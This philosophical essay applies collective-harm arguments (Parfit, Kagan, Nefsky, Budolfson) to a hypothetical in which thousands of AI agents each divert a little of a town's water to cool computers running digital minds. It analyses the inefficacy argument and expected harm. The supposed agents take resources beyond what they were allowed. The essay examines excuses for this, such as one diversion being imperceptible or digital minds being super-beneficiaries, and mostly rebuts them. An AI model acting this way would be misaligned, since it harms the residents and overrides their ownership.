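# Collective Harm from Many Small Diversions by AI Agents

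## What happens when many AI agents each divert a little?

In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, the philosopher Julia Nefsky describes collective harm cases, in which many acts together cause a serious harm but no single act seems to make a difference to it. For example, drivers together change the climate, but the climate would be in just as bad a state if one driver stayed at home. Philosophers have mostly argued about these cases using torturers, polluters, voters and shoppers as examples.

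AI agents could produce a collective harm case. Suppose that many of them each move a little of some resource from humans to digital minds. Nobody notices any single transfer, but together the transfers leave people without what they need. It is unclear whether any of the agents has done harm. Each might have only allowed a harm to happen, or none might have done anything wrong.

An AI agent is a running AI system that takes actions, and the relevant actions here are decisions about where a resource goes. Ten thousand running copies of one model count for now as ten thousand agents, though that is open to dispute.

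A digital mind is an AI system that has, or may have, interests of its own that count morally. It is uncertain whether any exist. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) suggest that digital minds might become real in the foreseeable future and that a few might even exist already. They also give reasons to expect that such minds could have strong claims on resources. Software copies fast, so digital minds could outnumber humans well within a human lifetime, and their claims would add up. They could also need much less energy than humans. If, for illustration, the energy that sustains one human for a month would sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would give 120 months of life instead of one. In a time of scarcity, that is a powerful argument for letting the digital minds have it. Shulman and Bostrom use the term super-beneficiary for a being that gets far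 more well-being from a unit of resource than a human does.

### The reservoir

A reservoir supplies a town of 10,000 residents with 100,000 litres of water a day, or 10 litres each. Ten thousand AI agents control the valves, and each can divert 10 litres a day. Any loss is spread evenly among the residents. If one agent diverts its 10 litres, each resident loses 1 millilitre, about twenty drops, and still has 9.999 litres. If all 10,000 agents do the same, they take the full 100,000 litres and the residents get no water.

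| Agents that divert | Water left for each resident per day |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.999 litres |
| 100 | 9.9 litres |
| 1,000 | 9 litres |
| 5,000 | 5 litres |
| 9,000 | 1 litre |
| 9,999 | 1 millilitre |
| 10,000 | nothing |

As the number of agents in this table rises, the residents eventually stop washing and then fall ill. Yet each additional agent takes only 1 millilitre from each resident. A resident with 1 millilitre to drink can't tell that she is any better off than a resident with none.

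Some facts about the case are stipulated. The water belongs to the residents, which matters because people and digital minds might also compete for unowned water, and Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could have the stronger claim to natural resources. Each agent knows what it is doing and roughly how many others are doing the same, so none can plead ignorance. The diverted water cools computers that run digital minds. The agents are neither wasting it nor acting out of spite, and it may even do more good in the cooling system than it did in the town. The case leaves open whether the agents planned this together.

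Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) applies the arithmetic of the reservoir case to giving instead of taking. A thousand altruists each pour a pint of water into a cart, which carries it to a thousand wounded men suffering from intense thirst. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, too little for him to notice, but all the pints together relieve him. Nefsky's retelling has ten thousand givers and ten thousand men, so one pint adds no more than a drop to what each man drinks. Extending the case to AI agents goes beyond anything Parfit wrote, though the arithmetic doesn't depend on who gives or takes the water.

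### Doing harm and allowing it

Doing harm means bringing it about, while allowing harm means failing to prevent harm that comes from elsewhere. Suppose you are driving two badly injured men to hospital when you see a third man, Charlie, stuck in the path of a rolling boulder. If you stop to free him, the two men will die. If you drive on and the boulder kills Charlie, you have allowed his death. Now suppose the boulder is blocking your road, and you can get through in time only by pushing it towards Charlie. If you push it and it kills him, you have done harm.

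In both versions one man dies and two live, but driving on seems permissible and pushing the boulder does not. The pair comes from *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, a survey of the debate over the principle that doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing it. Philosophers disagree about what distinguishes doing harm from allowing it, but on most of their accounts pushing the boulder counts as doing harm.

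People who accept this principle usually also accept constraints. A constraint is a moral bar on harming people that holds even when harming them would produce more good. *Objections to Utilitarianism and Responses* gives the standard illustration, in which a doctor could save five patients by killing Chuck, a healthy man in for a check-up, and using his organs. Killing Chuck seems monstrous even though it would save more lives. A constraint need not be absolute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes the philosopher Warren Quinn's view that the right against being harmed is much harder to override than the right to be helped, which leaves room for overriding it when enough is at stake.

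Suppose the digital minds gain more from the reservoir's water than the residents lose. If diverting the water counts as doing harm, a constraint may still forbid it. If it counts only as failing to help, much less is needed to justify it, and the larger gain would go a long way towards doing so, just as saving two lives justifies leaving Charlie where he is.

Quinn also gave a reason for thinking that people need constraints, and it fits the town's water fairly well. Something is mine, morally speaking, only if my say over it "can override the greater needs of others". He mainly had bodies in mind but extended the point to ownership. If agents may take the town's water whenever somebody else would gain more from it, then the residents never owned it in any sense that matters. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that Quinn's argument supports giving some rights precedence over others, but that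 he did not explain why the right against being harmed should be one of those given precedence. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results alone, reject constraints altogether.

Whether a constraint can bind a machine may depend on why constraints exist. Frances Kamm, also cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has pointed out that a machine can violate a victim's moral status just as a person can. If constraints exist because of what agents owe to victims, they apply to AI agents too. If they exist to protect the agent's own point of view, they might not apply to an AI system that has no experiences. The residents' complaint is about what others owe them, so it plausibly still holds when the water thieves are AI agents instead of humans.

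### Slicing the act

If a single agent diverted all 100,000 litres, it would plainly do harm, because 10,000 people who would otherwise have had water would have none. Dividing the work need not change this. If 10,000 agents each took the full ration of a different resident, each agent would plainly harm the resident whose ration it took.

If the same agents each take the same 10 litres from the common pool instead, the town loses as much water as before. But there is no longer any resident who would have had water if a particular agent had held back, and it seems that no single agent's diversion leaves anyone worse off.

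Parfit described a pair of cases like this involving torturers. In the first, each of a thousand torturers has one victim and turns a switch on that victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't feel the effect of any single turn, but ends up in severe pain. In the second, each torturer turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffer just as much, but no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit thought that each torturer acts just as wrongly in the second case as in the first, but it is difficult to explain why.

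If one agent had left its 10 litres in the reservoir, each resident would have had 1 millilitre. So although 10 litres is one resident's ration, it is wrong to say that each agent in effect deprived one resident of water. Parfit rejected as false the equivalent claim about the pints, that each altruist in effect gives one man a whole pint. If one altruist had kept his pint, each man would have had a thousandth of a pint less. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, rejects a similar proposal, that each person who takes part is responsible for an equal share of the total result. He argues that such a share does not show whether my own act changed anything.

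Kagan gives an example similar to the reservoir. Thousands of factories release a toxin through chimneys so tall that the wind scatters it over a huge area, and nobody breathes in more than one molecule from any one factory. One molecule more or less makes no difference to anyone's health, but many people breathe in enough molecules to fall ill. Each owner can apparently say truthfully that the sick would be just as sick if he had not polluted. Kagan believes that this appearance is misleading, but he grants that it is strong.

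### The inefficacy argument

The reasoning in all these cases has the same form: my act makes no difference, so I have no reason not to do it. Philosophers call this the inefficacy argument. Here is how it applies to one agent at the reservoir.

1. If this agent leaves its 10 litres alone, each resident has 1 millilitre more water that day.
2. Having 1 millilitre more or less makes no resident better or worse off, however much water the other agents have already taken.
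3. So no resident is worse off than they would have been if this agent had not diverted its 10 litres.
4. An act harms a person only if it leaves that person worse off than they would otherwise have been.
5. So this agent's diversion harms nobody.
6. If an act harms nobody, then the loss that people suffer gives no reason against doing it.
7. So the residents' loss of their water gives this agent no reason not to divert.

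The same seven steps apply to every other agent. If they all accept the argument, the town goes dry, though no agent has done anything it believes is wrong. Parfit described a human version, in which fishermen who share a lake believe they may ignore trivial effects on one another, so none of them limits his catch. None ever does what he believes is wrong, yet after a few seasons they cannot feed their children. Agents that run the same model may be even more prone to this than fishermen, since an argument that persuades one will probably persuade the rest.

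Step 1 is arithmetic, and steps 3, 5 and 7 follow from the steps before them, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject step 2, step 4 or step 6. Nefsky sorts the replies in the literature into two kinds. Some philosophers say that the single act does make a difference, or at least might. At the reservoir this means rejecting step 2, and Kagan's reply is of this kind. Others accept that the act makes no difference but argue that there is still a reason against it, which means rejecting step 4 or step 6. Nefsky thinks several attempts of the second kind do not yet work, because it remains unclear why fairness, say, or membership of a group should give me a reason to act when my act can do nothing towards the outcome. One can also accept the conclusion, but she thinks that would be very troubling, since morality would then lose its force in a wide range of cases where it ought to have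 some.

In Kagan's example, the factories do more bad than good, so a consequentialist wants to condemn the pollution, but the inefficacy argument implies that he cannot condemn any particular owner. At the reservoir, if digital minds gain more than the residents lose, a consequentialist may not want to condemn the diversions at all. The residents' protection then rests on the constraint against doing harm. If the inefficacy argument is sound, that constraint is easy to avoid, because someone forbidden to take the town's water with one agent can take it with ten thousand that each divert a little. Neither Kagan nor Nefsky discusses AI agents or draws this conclusion, but it seems to follow from the argument as it stands.

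A quick answer is that the agents took what belonged to other people, which violates the residents' rights whether or not it harms anyone. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, accepts this sort of answer for a group assault, where someone who joins in violates the victim's rights even if the outcome would have been the same without him. An agent that opens a valve on other people's water looks more like someone who joins an assault than like a shopper. But this answer supports only a weak complaint against each agent. Each resident can accuse any one agent only of stealing twenty drops, and a right over twenty drops is easy to outweigh. The complaint that matters is that the residents have nothing to drink, and to press it against a single agent, they must connect that agent's act to the whole of their loss.

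Citing the constraint against harming people is not enough either. In *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology*, Budolfson argues that if a single act makes no difference to the harm anyone suffers, a constraint against adding to people's harm does not obviously cover it. His example is people who buy meat from factory farms. He stresses that the producers, not these shoppers, are the main cause of the animals' suffering, whereas voters together are the main cause of an election's result. The agents resemble the voters in this respect, because together they cause the entire drought. The case for applying the constraint to them is therefore stronger than the case for applying it to the shoppers.

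## Can a loss too small to notice be a harm?

Step 2 of the inefficacy argument, the claim that a millilitre more or less makes no resident better or worse off, is the easiest to accept. Nobody could notice a missing millilitre, and a loss nobody could notice naturally seems harmless. In 1975 the philosopher Jonathan Glover challenged that intuition with a story about beans.

In an example from Glover, a hundred armed bandits raid a village at lunchtime. Each ties up one of the hundred tribesmen and eats his plate of beans. A week later the bandits come back hungry, but with some qualms about robbing the same people again. They notice that each plate holds 100 beans, and that nobody can detect the difference a single bean makes to the pleasure of a lunch. So each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The tribesmen again lose all their beans and go hungry, but the bandits leave pleased with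 themselves because each has done "no more than sub-threshold harm to each person" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013).

An AI agent that takes one resident's whole ration is like a bandit on the first raid, and an agent that takes a millilitre from everyone is like a bandit on the second. Glover thought the second raid was as bad as the first, and drew from it what he called the Principle of Divisibility. As the course notes for Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) explain, the principle holds that if an act does someone too little harm to detect, we should count it as a fraction of a detectable harm, not as zero. Suppose 100 millilitres is the smallest loss a resident would notice. Taking one millilitre from each of 10,000 residents then does each of them a hundredth of a noticeable harm, or a hundred noticeable harms in total.

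The bandits wouldn't accept this principle. They think a fraction of a noticeable harm is no harm at all, just as half the votes needed to win an election don't win half an election. Glover needs a reason to think small harms add up in a way that votes don't, and Parfit tried to give one.

### Parfit's argument

Parfit thought that people who reason like the bandits are making a mistake in moral mathematics, and he listed five such mistakes.

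1. People credit each member of a group with an equal share of whatever the group produces.
2. They judge an act only by the effects of that particular act and ignore what a set of acts does together.
3. They ignore very small chances, even when those chances would affect very many people or when people take them very many times.
4. They ignore very small effects on very large numbers of people.
5. They ignore imperceptible effects on very large numbers of people.

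Parfit relied heavily on correcting the second mistake, holding that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. But he also argued directly against the fifth mistake, the one the bandits make.

Few would dispute that people can be harmed by causes they don't notice. If I expose you to radiation that gives you cancer many years later, you may never learn the cause, but you will notice the cancer. Parfit was interested in effects that the victim could never notice.

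Parfit used the altruists and their water cart to argue that imperceptible effects matter. To make the case as hard for himself as he could, he stipulated that the water only relieves the men's thirst and does nothing for their health, because relief of suffering is the benefit that most plausibly has to be perceptible to count. A hundred altruists have already poured in their pints, so each of the thousand men will drink at least a tenth of a pint. One more pint would give each man another thousandth of a pint, which is too little for him to notice. Parfit then considered two claims that both sound right.

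- **A:** Someone's pain can't get better or worse by an amount that he could not possibly notice.
- **B:** "At least as bad as" is transitive for pains. If the pain in a second outcome is at least as bad as in a first, and the pain in a third is at least as bad as in the second, then the pain in the third is at least as bad as in the first.

If we add the remaining pints one at a time, the men can't notice the 101st, so by A their thirst is at least as bad with 101 pints as with 100. They can't notice the 102nd either, so by A their thirst is at least as bad with 102 pints as with 101, and by B at least as bad as with 100. Repeating this step for every pint implies that men who drink a whole pint are at least as thirsty as they would have been after a tenth of a pint. This is absurd, so either A or B must be false.

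Parfit rejected A. He thought that a pain is worse, in the sense that matters morally, if the person minds it more or wants it more strongly to stop. Someone can mind a pain slightly less without being able to tell that he does.

The same reasoning applies in reverse at the reservoir. A implies that no diversion makes any resident thirstier than she was before it, and B implies that a resident whose tap has run dry is no thirstier than she was with 10 litres. So anyone who defends step 2 on the grounds that nobody's thirst gets noticeably worse has to explain what is wrong with B.

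### Can pain get worse without feeling worse?

Kagan accepts that there may be imperceptible harms if there is more to well-being than experience. Hedonists, who hold that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse, will find it hard to believe in a harm that never affects anyone's experience. But Kagan thinks the difficulty isn't confined to hedonists, because pain makes a life go worse on any plausible theory, and in some cases it is the only harm at issue.

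Kagan uses a simpler version of Parfit's torturers, with one victim and a machine with 1,000 identical switches, each controlled by a different person. The victim feels no pain when all the switches are off and is in agony when they are all on, though the machine does him no lasting damage. The victim can never tell whether one switch more or less is on. Kagan says that if a thousand switches are too few to guarantee this, the example can use ten thousand or a million.

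Suppose 778 people have flipped their switches. The victim can't tell the difference between this and only 777 having done so. The current is slightly stronger and his neurons may be firing slightly faster, but Kagan can't see why that would matter if it doesn't hurt more. He isn't sure it even makes sense to talk about an imperceptible increase in pain.

This is a reasonable objection to Parfit, but it leaves Kagan with a problem, because the victim does end up in agony. Kagan responds by arguing that a machine like this can't exist.

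### Asking the victim at every switch

Kagan's argument is a reductio, which means that he assumes the machine works as described and derives a contradiction.

1. With no switches flipped, the victim is in no pain. If you ask him "are you in pain?", he answers no.
2. With all 1,000 flipped, he answers yes.
3. Assume that each state feels exactly like the one before it.
4. Then with one switch flipped he must still answer no, because a different answer would show that the two states felt different to him.
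5. With two switches flipped he must give the same answer as with one, and so on all the way to 1,000, where he must still answer no.
6. This contradicts line 2. So at least one state feels different from the one before it.

Pain can also get worse just because it has lasted longer. To rule this out, we have to compare the answer the victim would give right now with 500 switches flipped to the answer he would give right now with 499.

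Kagan expects the victim to hedge rather than go from a flat no to a flat yes at a single switch. At first the victim is sure that he is in no pain, then he is a little less sure, and later he reports some very mild discomfort. But there must be a first state in which he hedges his no. Neighbouring states might differ only in that he reports discomfort eleven times out of a hundred instead of ten.

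One might object that we can infer from the victim's answers that something changed between, say, states 66 and 67, but this doesn't mean that he can perceive the change. Kagan replies that the answers are spontaneous reports of how the victim feels, so if the reports differ, the feelings differ. Even if the victim can't tell state 66 from state 67 when he compares them directly, he might find that 66 feels like state 0 and 67 doesn't. Kagan doesn't much mind if someone still calls the difference imperceptible, provided they agree that the victim feels different.

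If you ask a resident of the town at a set hour on a set day whether she is thirsty, she says no if no agent has diverted any water and yes if every agent has. So if the 10,000 missing millilitres are removed one at a time, at least one removal must change her answer.

### Is this just the paradox of the heap?

In *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011), Nefsky replied that Kagan draws his conclusion too quickly, because the switches may form a sorites series. The classic example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), is a heap of wheat. One grain isn't a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one, so it seems that no number of grains could make a heap. The reasoning must be wrong somewhere, but it is hard to believe that one particular grain, say the 4,312th, makes the heap.

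Nefsky points out that words for experiences, such as "looks red" and "sounds loud", also generate series like this. "In pain" may be another such term. If so, the victim's answer has to change at some switch, but that switch may not have made him feel any different. He may have reached the borderline cases, where either answer would be acceptable.

In a passage that Chappell (2013) quotes in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms*, Nefsky illustrates this with a machine that registers charge only in whole kilovolts. You raise the voltage one nanovolt at a time until it is so close to a kilovolt that the reading could change at any moment, and then it does. Nefsky denies that the last nanovolt was responsible. The voltage was already near a kilovolt, and mechanical or environmental factors probably determined exactly when the reading changed. She thinks the torturers are in a similar position.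 If one of them had held back, something else would have set off the change for the worse. In a later summary of the paper for *Featured Philosop-her*, Nefsky (2016) wrote that in some cases one's act has no chance at all of making a difference.

*Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects* (Spiekermann 2014) defends the coherence of such cases. You can lay patches of colour in a row so that each looks the same as its neighbours, but the first and last are plainly different colours. So "looks the same as" isn't transitive, and perhaps "feels the same as" isn't either. If it isn't, every state of the torture machine could feel the same as the one before it, even though the last feels nothing like the first. Line 5 of Kagan's argument would then fail, because he carries the victim's answer over from one state to the next, which assumes that sameness of feeling is transitive.

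Chappell thinks the kilovolt example confuses the question of which nanovolt came last before the reading changed with the question of whether the reading would have changed with one nanovolt fewer. If the temperature, the vibrations and everything else are held fixed at the moment of the change, there must be some lowest voltage at which the reading changes, and a nanovolt below that it doesn't. The environment can affect which nanovolt matters, but it doesn't follow that none of them does.

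Repeating the comparison also helps to deal with the noise. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy used repeated comparisons in *Self Torture and Group Beneficence* (1997), which Kagan cites as containing an idea similar to his own. An argument of this kind for the torture machine would put the victim in each state thousands of times, in random order, and ask him each time whether he is in pain. In state 0 he never says yes, and in state 1,000 he always does. The rate of yes answers has to rise from 0 to 100 per cent over 1,000 switches, an average of a tenth of a percentage point per switch. So at least one switch raises it by at least that much, even if no single comparison would reveal this. If two states felt the same, it would be hard to explain why he reports pain more often in one of them. It seems far-fetched that the extra current affects what he says without affecting how much it hurts.

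In Warren Quinn's self-torturer thought experiment, one person takes every step and suffers all the harm. He wears a device with a dial that goes from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one, never down, and he gets $10,000 each time he does. He can't feel any difference between adjacent settings, so every week he seems to have a good reason to turn the dial. By the end he has $10 million and is in such agony that he would give all of it back to return to 0. Nobody else did this to him, so the harm must come from his own turns.

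Some of the turns may harm him more than he can tell. Or he may care about something vague, like a life relatively free of pain, which a long run of turns takes away although no single turn does. But if no turn ever ends that life, he must still be living it at setting 1,000, and he plainly isn't. The puzzle remains even if he can feel each turn slightly, since $10,000 may well be worth one small twinge. His trouble seems to come from considering the turns one at a time, whether or not he can feel them.

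Chappell also has a more general reply to Nefsky. In Kagan's example of the overfished lake, Nefsky suggests that there may be no sharp boundary between a fish population that can replenish itself and one that can't. Chappell answers that only our description of the population as healthy is vague. The effect on the fish is a matter of degree, and near the blurry boundary each fish someone takes, or every few, makes things a bit worse. Similarly, he thinks it may be vague whether someone counts as being in pain, but how much it hurts is a matter of degree.

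In *Making a vague difference*, Gunnemyr (2024) gives probably the fairest verdict on the dispute. He argues that the best theories of vagueness all imply a threshold in every collective harm case. On the epistemic view, there is a sharp line between heaps and non-heaps, but we can't know where it is. Supervaluationists say that however you make the word "heap" precise, some grain makes the difference, though which grain depends on the definition you choose. Gunnemyr reaches the same result with three-valued logic. So Kagan is right that there is always a threshold. But the threshold may not be perceptible, and if only perceptible differences matter morally, crossing it may do no harm.

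Gunnemyr also finds problems with two other versions of Kagan's argument. One depends on the controversial assumption that "cannot perceive the difference between" is transitive. The other depends on the assumption that some third state always reveals the difference between two neighbouring ones, as state 0 did for states 66 and 67.

So Nefsky seems to be right that Kagan hasn't shown that some pair of adjacent states is perceptibly different. But it isn't clear that Kagan needs to. An "imperceptible" difference might be one that the victim can't detect when he compares two states, or one that doesn't affect how he feels. Replying to a commenter who thought that only noticeable differences in pain matter, Chappell imagines being so bad at introspection that even a fairly large increase in pain wouldn't change his reports. He would still feel more pain, and surely that is what would be bad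 for him.

Parfit's argument from A and B implies that some switch must make the victim's pain worse, whether or not he can detect it. Spiekermann avoids this conclusion by in effect rejecting B. He measures harm by what the victim experiences as harmful, and denies that "experienced as equally harmful" is transitive. He then needs another explanation of why each act is wrong, and appeals to what the act could cause together with other acts. That is a lot to accept in order to claim that no single switch hurts anyone. It seems more likely that some switches do hurt, very slightly, and that people are bad at noticing.

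### What do the residents lose?

Spiekermann distinguishes the impact of an act from the harm it does. We can measure impact, such as voltage or the quantity of poison, but it counts as harm only if a further principle connects it to what is bad for people.

Most of what AI agents could divert is easy to measure. When we call the loss of a millilitre of water unnoticeable, we mean that residents can't sense it, but the water is still missing, and an agent with a good enough flow meter could record the loss. None of these philosophers discusses AI agents, but their arguments apply differently depending on which kind of loss the agents cause.

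Money is the clearest case. If each of 10,000 agents moves one cent a day out of each of 10,000 bank accounts, each agent moves $100 a day and each account holder loses $100 a day. No account holder would feel the loss of any one cent, but each cent is still missing from the account. The cents taken by a single agent also add up over time, to $3.65 per account in a year. Spiekermann makes a similar point about driving. A short pleasure drive may have no perceptible effect, but the same cannot be said of a whole year's emissions.

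Water is also a quantity, but people mostly value it for what they can do with it. Some of those uses involve no sensation. A resident's body can be slightly short of water before she feels thirsty, and the body can be damaged without pain. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, points out that besides the deaths and illnesses after the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak, many people suffered effects that were supposedly imperceptible and painless but still slightly harmful. If health is part of well-being, someone can be worse off without feeling any different.

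The loss of a quantity such as electricity can do harm suddenly. In Glover's example, people use electric heaters when power is limited and together cause a shutdown. Until the supply fails, one more heater may make no difference to anyone's comfort.

For sensations such as thirst, cold, pain and the gloom of a polluted sky, an agent can at least argue that a change nobody feels is no harm. Kagan's reductio and Parfit's argument both apply to these cases.

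It is less clear whether a tiny loss can be unfair. A commenter on Chappell's post raises a case of Nefsky's in which two people have an equal claim to millions of gallons of water, and one of them gets a single extra drop. The commenter thinks this isn't unfair, because only rough equality matters. Chappell admits that this example is more compelling than pain, but suggests that each drop might make the division very slightly less fair. If the commenter is right, a single diversion doesn't make the division of water between residents and digital minds any less fair. An agent's excuse that its own diversion is too small to matter is probably strongest when the alleged harm is unfairness.

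Step 2 is false for losses of quantity if having less money or poorer health makes a person worse off. An agent that diverts 10 litres leaves each resident with slightly less, and it can claim only that the loss is tiny. How much a tiny loss matters depends on how much the person has left. If an agent knows that 8,500 others have opened their valves, it knows it is taking a millilitre from each of a group of people who have 1.5 litres left for the day, which is worse than taking it from people who have 10 litres. A millilitre matters less again when almost no water is left, since having one millilitre is hardly better than having none.

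The agent has a better excuse when the harm is thirst, but it can't say that no diversion ever makes anyone thirstier. Suppose that all 10,000 agents divert water, and that each of the 10,000 residents changes their answer to "are you thirsty?" at least once as a result. On average, then, a diversion changes at least one answer. Residents differ in size, age and health, so their answers will probably change at many different points, and many of the diversions will make somebody thirstier. If all the residents were exactly alike, a single diversion could change all 10,000 answers and the rest could change none. Even then, an agent that didn't know which diversion was its own could claim only that its diversion probably made nobody thirstier.

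## Does each small diversion carry an expected harm?

An agent that can't tell whether its diversion hurts anybody can still ask how likely it is to hurt someone, and how badly. The expected harm is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. If I point a revolver with one loaded chamber at you and pull the trigger, I probably won't harm you, but I have clearly acted wrongly. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, uses an example like this to explain why several philosophers think expected harm answers the inefficacy argument.

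Kagan gives the most detailed answer. He thinks all collective harm cases are threshold cases, in which most acts change nothing but some number of them triggers a large harm. Using the example of a torture machine, he argues that even tiny increases in current must make a difference at some point.

### The fishing village and the butcher

In one of Kagan's examples, a village lives off the fish in a small lake. If each fisher keeps to a fixed catch, the fish breed fast enough to replace what the village takes. Taking one extra fish seems to make no difference. But if several dozen people each take an extra fish, the population crashes and the whole village suffers. Each of them can apparently say that the population would have crashed even if he hadn't taken his extra fish.

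Kagan thinks a fish population recovers completely until the catch reaches some unknown point, rather than weakening a little with each extra fish. One fish too many then makes it crash. Any one person's fish probably isn't the one that triggers the crash, but it might be, and the crash is so bad that even a small chance of triggering it counts heavily against taking the fish.

Suppose that n people act, that exactly one of their acts triggers the harm, and that nobody knows which. Call the size of the whole harm B. Call the total good that the acts do g, and suppose that each act does an equal part of it. Then each act certainly does g/n of good and has a 1 in n chance of bringing about B, so its expected value is

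g/n − B/n = (g − B)/n

This expected value is negative whenever B is greater than g. Adding more people moves each act's expected value closer to zero but can't make it positive. If there are several triggers instead of one, each causes less harm, but any given act is more likely to be a trigger, and the expected value is still negative.

Kagan is careful to say only that a consequentialist condemns such an act, not that it is wrong. Most acts in these cases trigger nothing and so turn out well, and he leaves open exactly what the fault is in an act that had a bad expected value but did no damage.

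He then applies the calculation to buying a chicken, assuming that a chicken's suffering on a factory farm outweighs a diner's pleasure in eating it. Chickens come in crates of 25, so the butcher orders another crate only after selling 25 birds. The 25th purchase condemns another 25 chickens, and the other 24 change nothing. A buyer doesn't know which purchase is theirs, only that it has a 1 in 25 chance of causing the suffering of 25 chickens. The expected harm is one chicken's suffering. It doesn't matter whether the butcher orders after every 50 sales or every 144, because a butcher who neither runs out of chickens nor lets them pile up must order about as many as he sells.

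Kagan then corrects this version, which treats the 25th buyer as the only one who makes a difference. Suppose exactly 25 people buy a chicken today. If any one of them had stayed at home, the butcher would have sold only 24 and wouldn't have ordered another crate, so all 25 made a difference. Now suppose 67 people buy a chicken. The butcher orders two crates, and he would still have ordered two if any one of the 67 had stayed at home. Even the person who bought the 50th chicken and turned the light red made no difference, because the next customer would have turned it red instead.

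So your place in the queue doesn't matter. If the total number of buyers is an exact multiple of 25, each buyer makes a difference of 25 chickens, and otherwise none of them makes any difference. If you have no idea how many people will buy, there is a 1 in 25 chance that the total is a multiple of 25, so the expected harm is still one chicken's suffering.

### The standpipes

We can turn the reservoir case into a threshold case by changing how the water is distributed. Suppose the residents get their water from 100 standpipes in the street, each serving 100 people. For every 100 agents that divert their 10 litres, the waterworks closes one standpipe for the day, and 100 people get no water. A small tank covers any shortfall of less than 1,000 litres, so 99 diversions hurt nobody. If all 10,000 agents divert, all the standpipes close and the town is as dry as in the original case.

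An agent makes a difference if the number of agents that divert, including itself, is an exact multiple of 100. If it has no idea how many others will divert, the chance of this is 1 in 100, and its diversion would then cut off 100 people. Its expected harm is therefore one resident's daily water, the same amount it would take by emptying one resident's bucket.

This resembles the view, which Kagan rejects, that each agent is responsible for an equal share of the total harm. The two views agree here only because the agent knows so little about the others. Learning more could greatly change the expected harm of its diversion but would not change its share.

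The philosopher Allan Gibbard, whom Budolfson quotes, explained in 1971 why an agent's expected harm often equals the average harm per agent. He imagined people cheating during a gas shortage. The total harm from n cheats is the harm done by the first, plus the harm the second adds, and so on. If you are equally likely to be anywhere in that series, your expected harm is the total divided by n.

Gibbard's reasoning doesn't depend on where the thresholds are. Suppose the town had a single water main instead of standpipes, and the main would fail for everyone at the 7,000th diversion. An agent that thought every total equally likely would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of cutting off 10,000 people, so the expected harm would again be one resident's daily water. The same applies if each diversion takes a millilitre from every resident, as in the original reservoir case, provided that the harms of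 the steps add up to the harm of the drought. Someone who thinks a step too small to notice does no harm will reject that condition. That objection doesn't apply to the standpipes, because a hundred people with no water will notice.

### What if the town has a reserve tank?

Budolfson thinks the mistake is to assume that each act has a 1/n chance of crossing a threshold. Often we don't know exactly how many other people will act, but we know enough to be confident that the total won't be near a threshold.

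He imagines Richard, who prints paper T-shirts with a slogan in praise of consequentialism. Richard prints 20,000 at the start of each month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. A neighbour buys the rest and burns them in his stove. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month, so there is a threshold. But a purchase would have an expected effect of one extra T-shirt only if there were a 1 in 5,000 chance that exactly 18,001 people would buy one that month. Given Richard's sales record, the chance is far smaller, so the expected effect is practically zero.

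Meat also has buffers of this kind, since some of it goes out of date and becomes food for dogs or other animals. This waste is small compared with Richard's, but Budolfson argues that a buffer's reliability matters more than its size. He compares it to voting, where your vote has almost no chance of deciding a large election if you have very reliable information that one candidate is clearly ahead.

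If the reservoir has a buffer, such as a reserve tank that absorbs the first 2,000 diversions, the first standpipe closes at the 2,100th diversion. If all 10,000 agents divert, 80 standpipes close instead of 100. An agent's expected harm then depends on what it knows about the total number of diversions, including its own. In the table, every total within a range is equally likely.

| What the agent knows about the total | Chance that its diversion closes a standpipe | Expected harm, in residents' daily water |
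|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 10,000 | 0.8% | 0.8 |
| From 1 to 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| From 1,501 to 2,500 | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| From 5,001 to 6,000 | 1% | 1 |
| Exactly 6,100 | 100% | 100 |
| Exactly 6,150 | 0 | 0 |

The tank has only a modest effect on expected harm when an agent doesn't know how many others will divert or whether the tank is already empty. It removes the expected harm entirely if the agent knows that few others will divert, and has no effect if the agent knows the tank is already empty.

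Knowing roughly how many agents will divert water does little to reduce the expected harm of a diversion unless the town has a tank. Suppose each of the other agents has a 1 in 10 chance of diverting, independently of the rest, so about 1,000 will divert, give or take 30. Without the tank, the chance that the total is exactly 1,000 is still about 1.3 per cent, and the expected harm is slightly more than one resident's daily water. With the tank, a standpipe would close only if the total were more than double the expected number, so the expected harm is practically zero. Budolfson's objection therefore works well against the expected harm argument in towns with a large reserve and few computers that use a lot of water.

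But the buffer itself can involve harm. In a footnote, Budolfson mentions that many ranchers respond to bad market conditions by feeding their cattle less. The number of cattle stays the same, but the cattle go hungry. Residents could similarly keep all the standpipes open by washing less and letting their gardens die. Each diversion might then have no effect on the number of open standpipes but still make people worse off.

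Budolfson also applies his objection to electricity, which AI agents could well divert to digital minds. He says that turning off your lights changes the voltage in your neighbourhood by an amount the power company can't measure, and that your saving is lost to rounding when the company adds up its meter readings. This seems to be his weakest example. If a house draws more power, either a generator has to work slightly harder or other customers get slightly less, even if nobody can measure the difference.

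### Can a buffer make the harm small enough to ignore?

The philosopher Alastair Norcross argued in 2004 that someone who gives up chicken might have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a difference, but that the difference would be 250,000 fewer chickens a year. The expected reduction is therefore 25 chickens a year, the number he assumed an average person eats. Critics replied that the market is more complicated. Nefsky pointed out that a factory farm might keep producing as much as it can, and that if one butcher orders fewer chickens, the distributor might look for another client.

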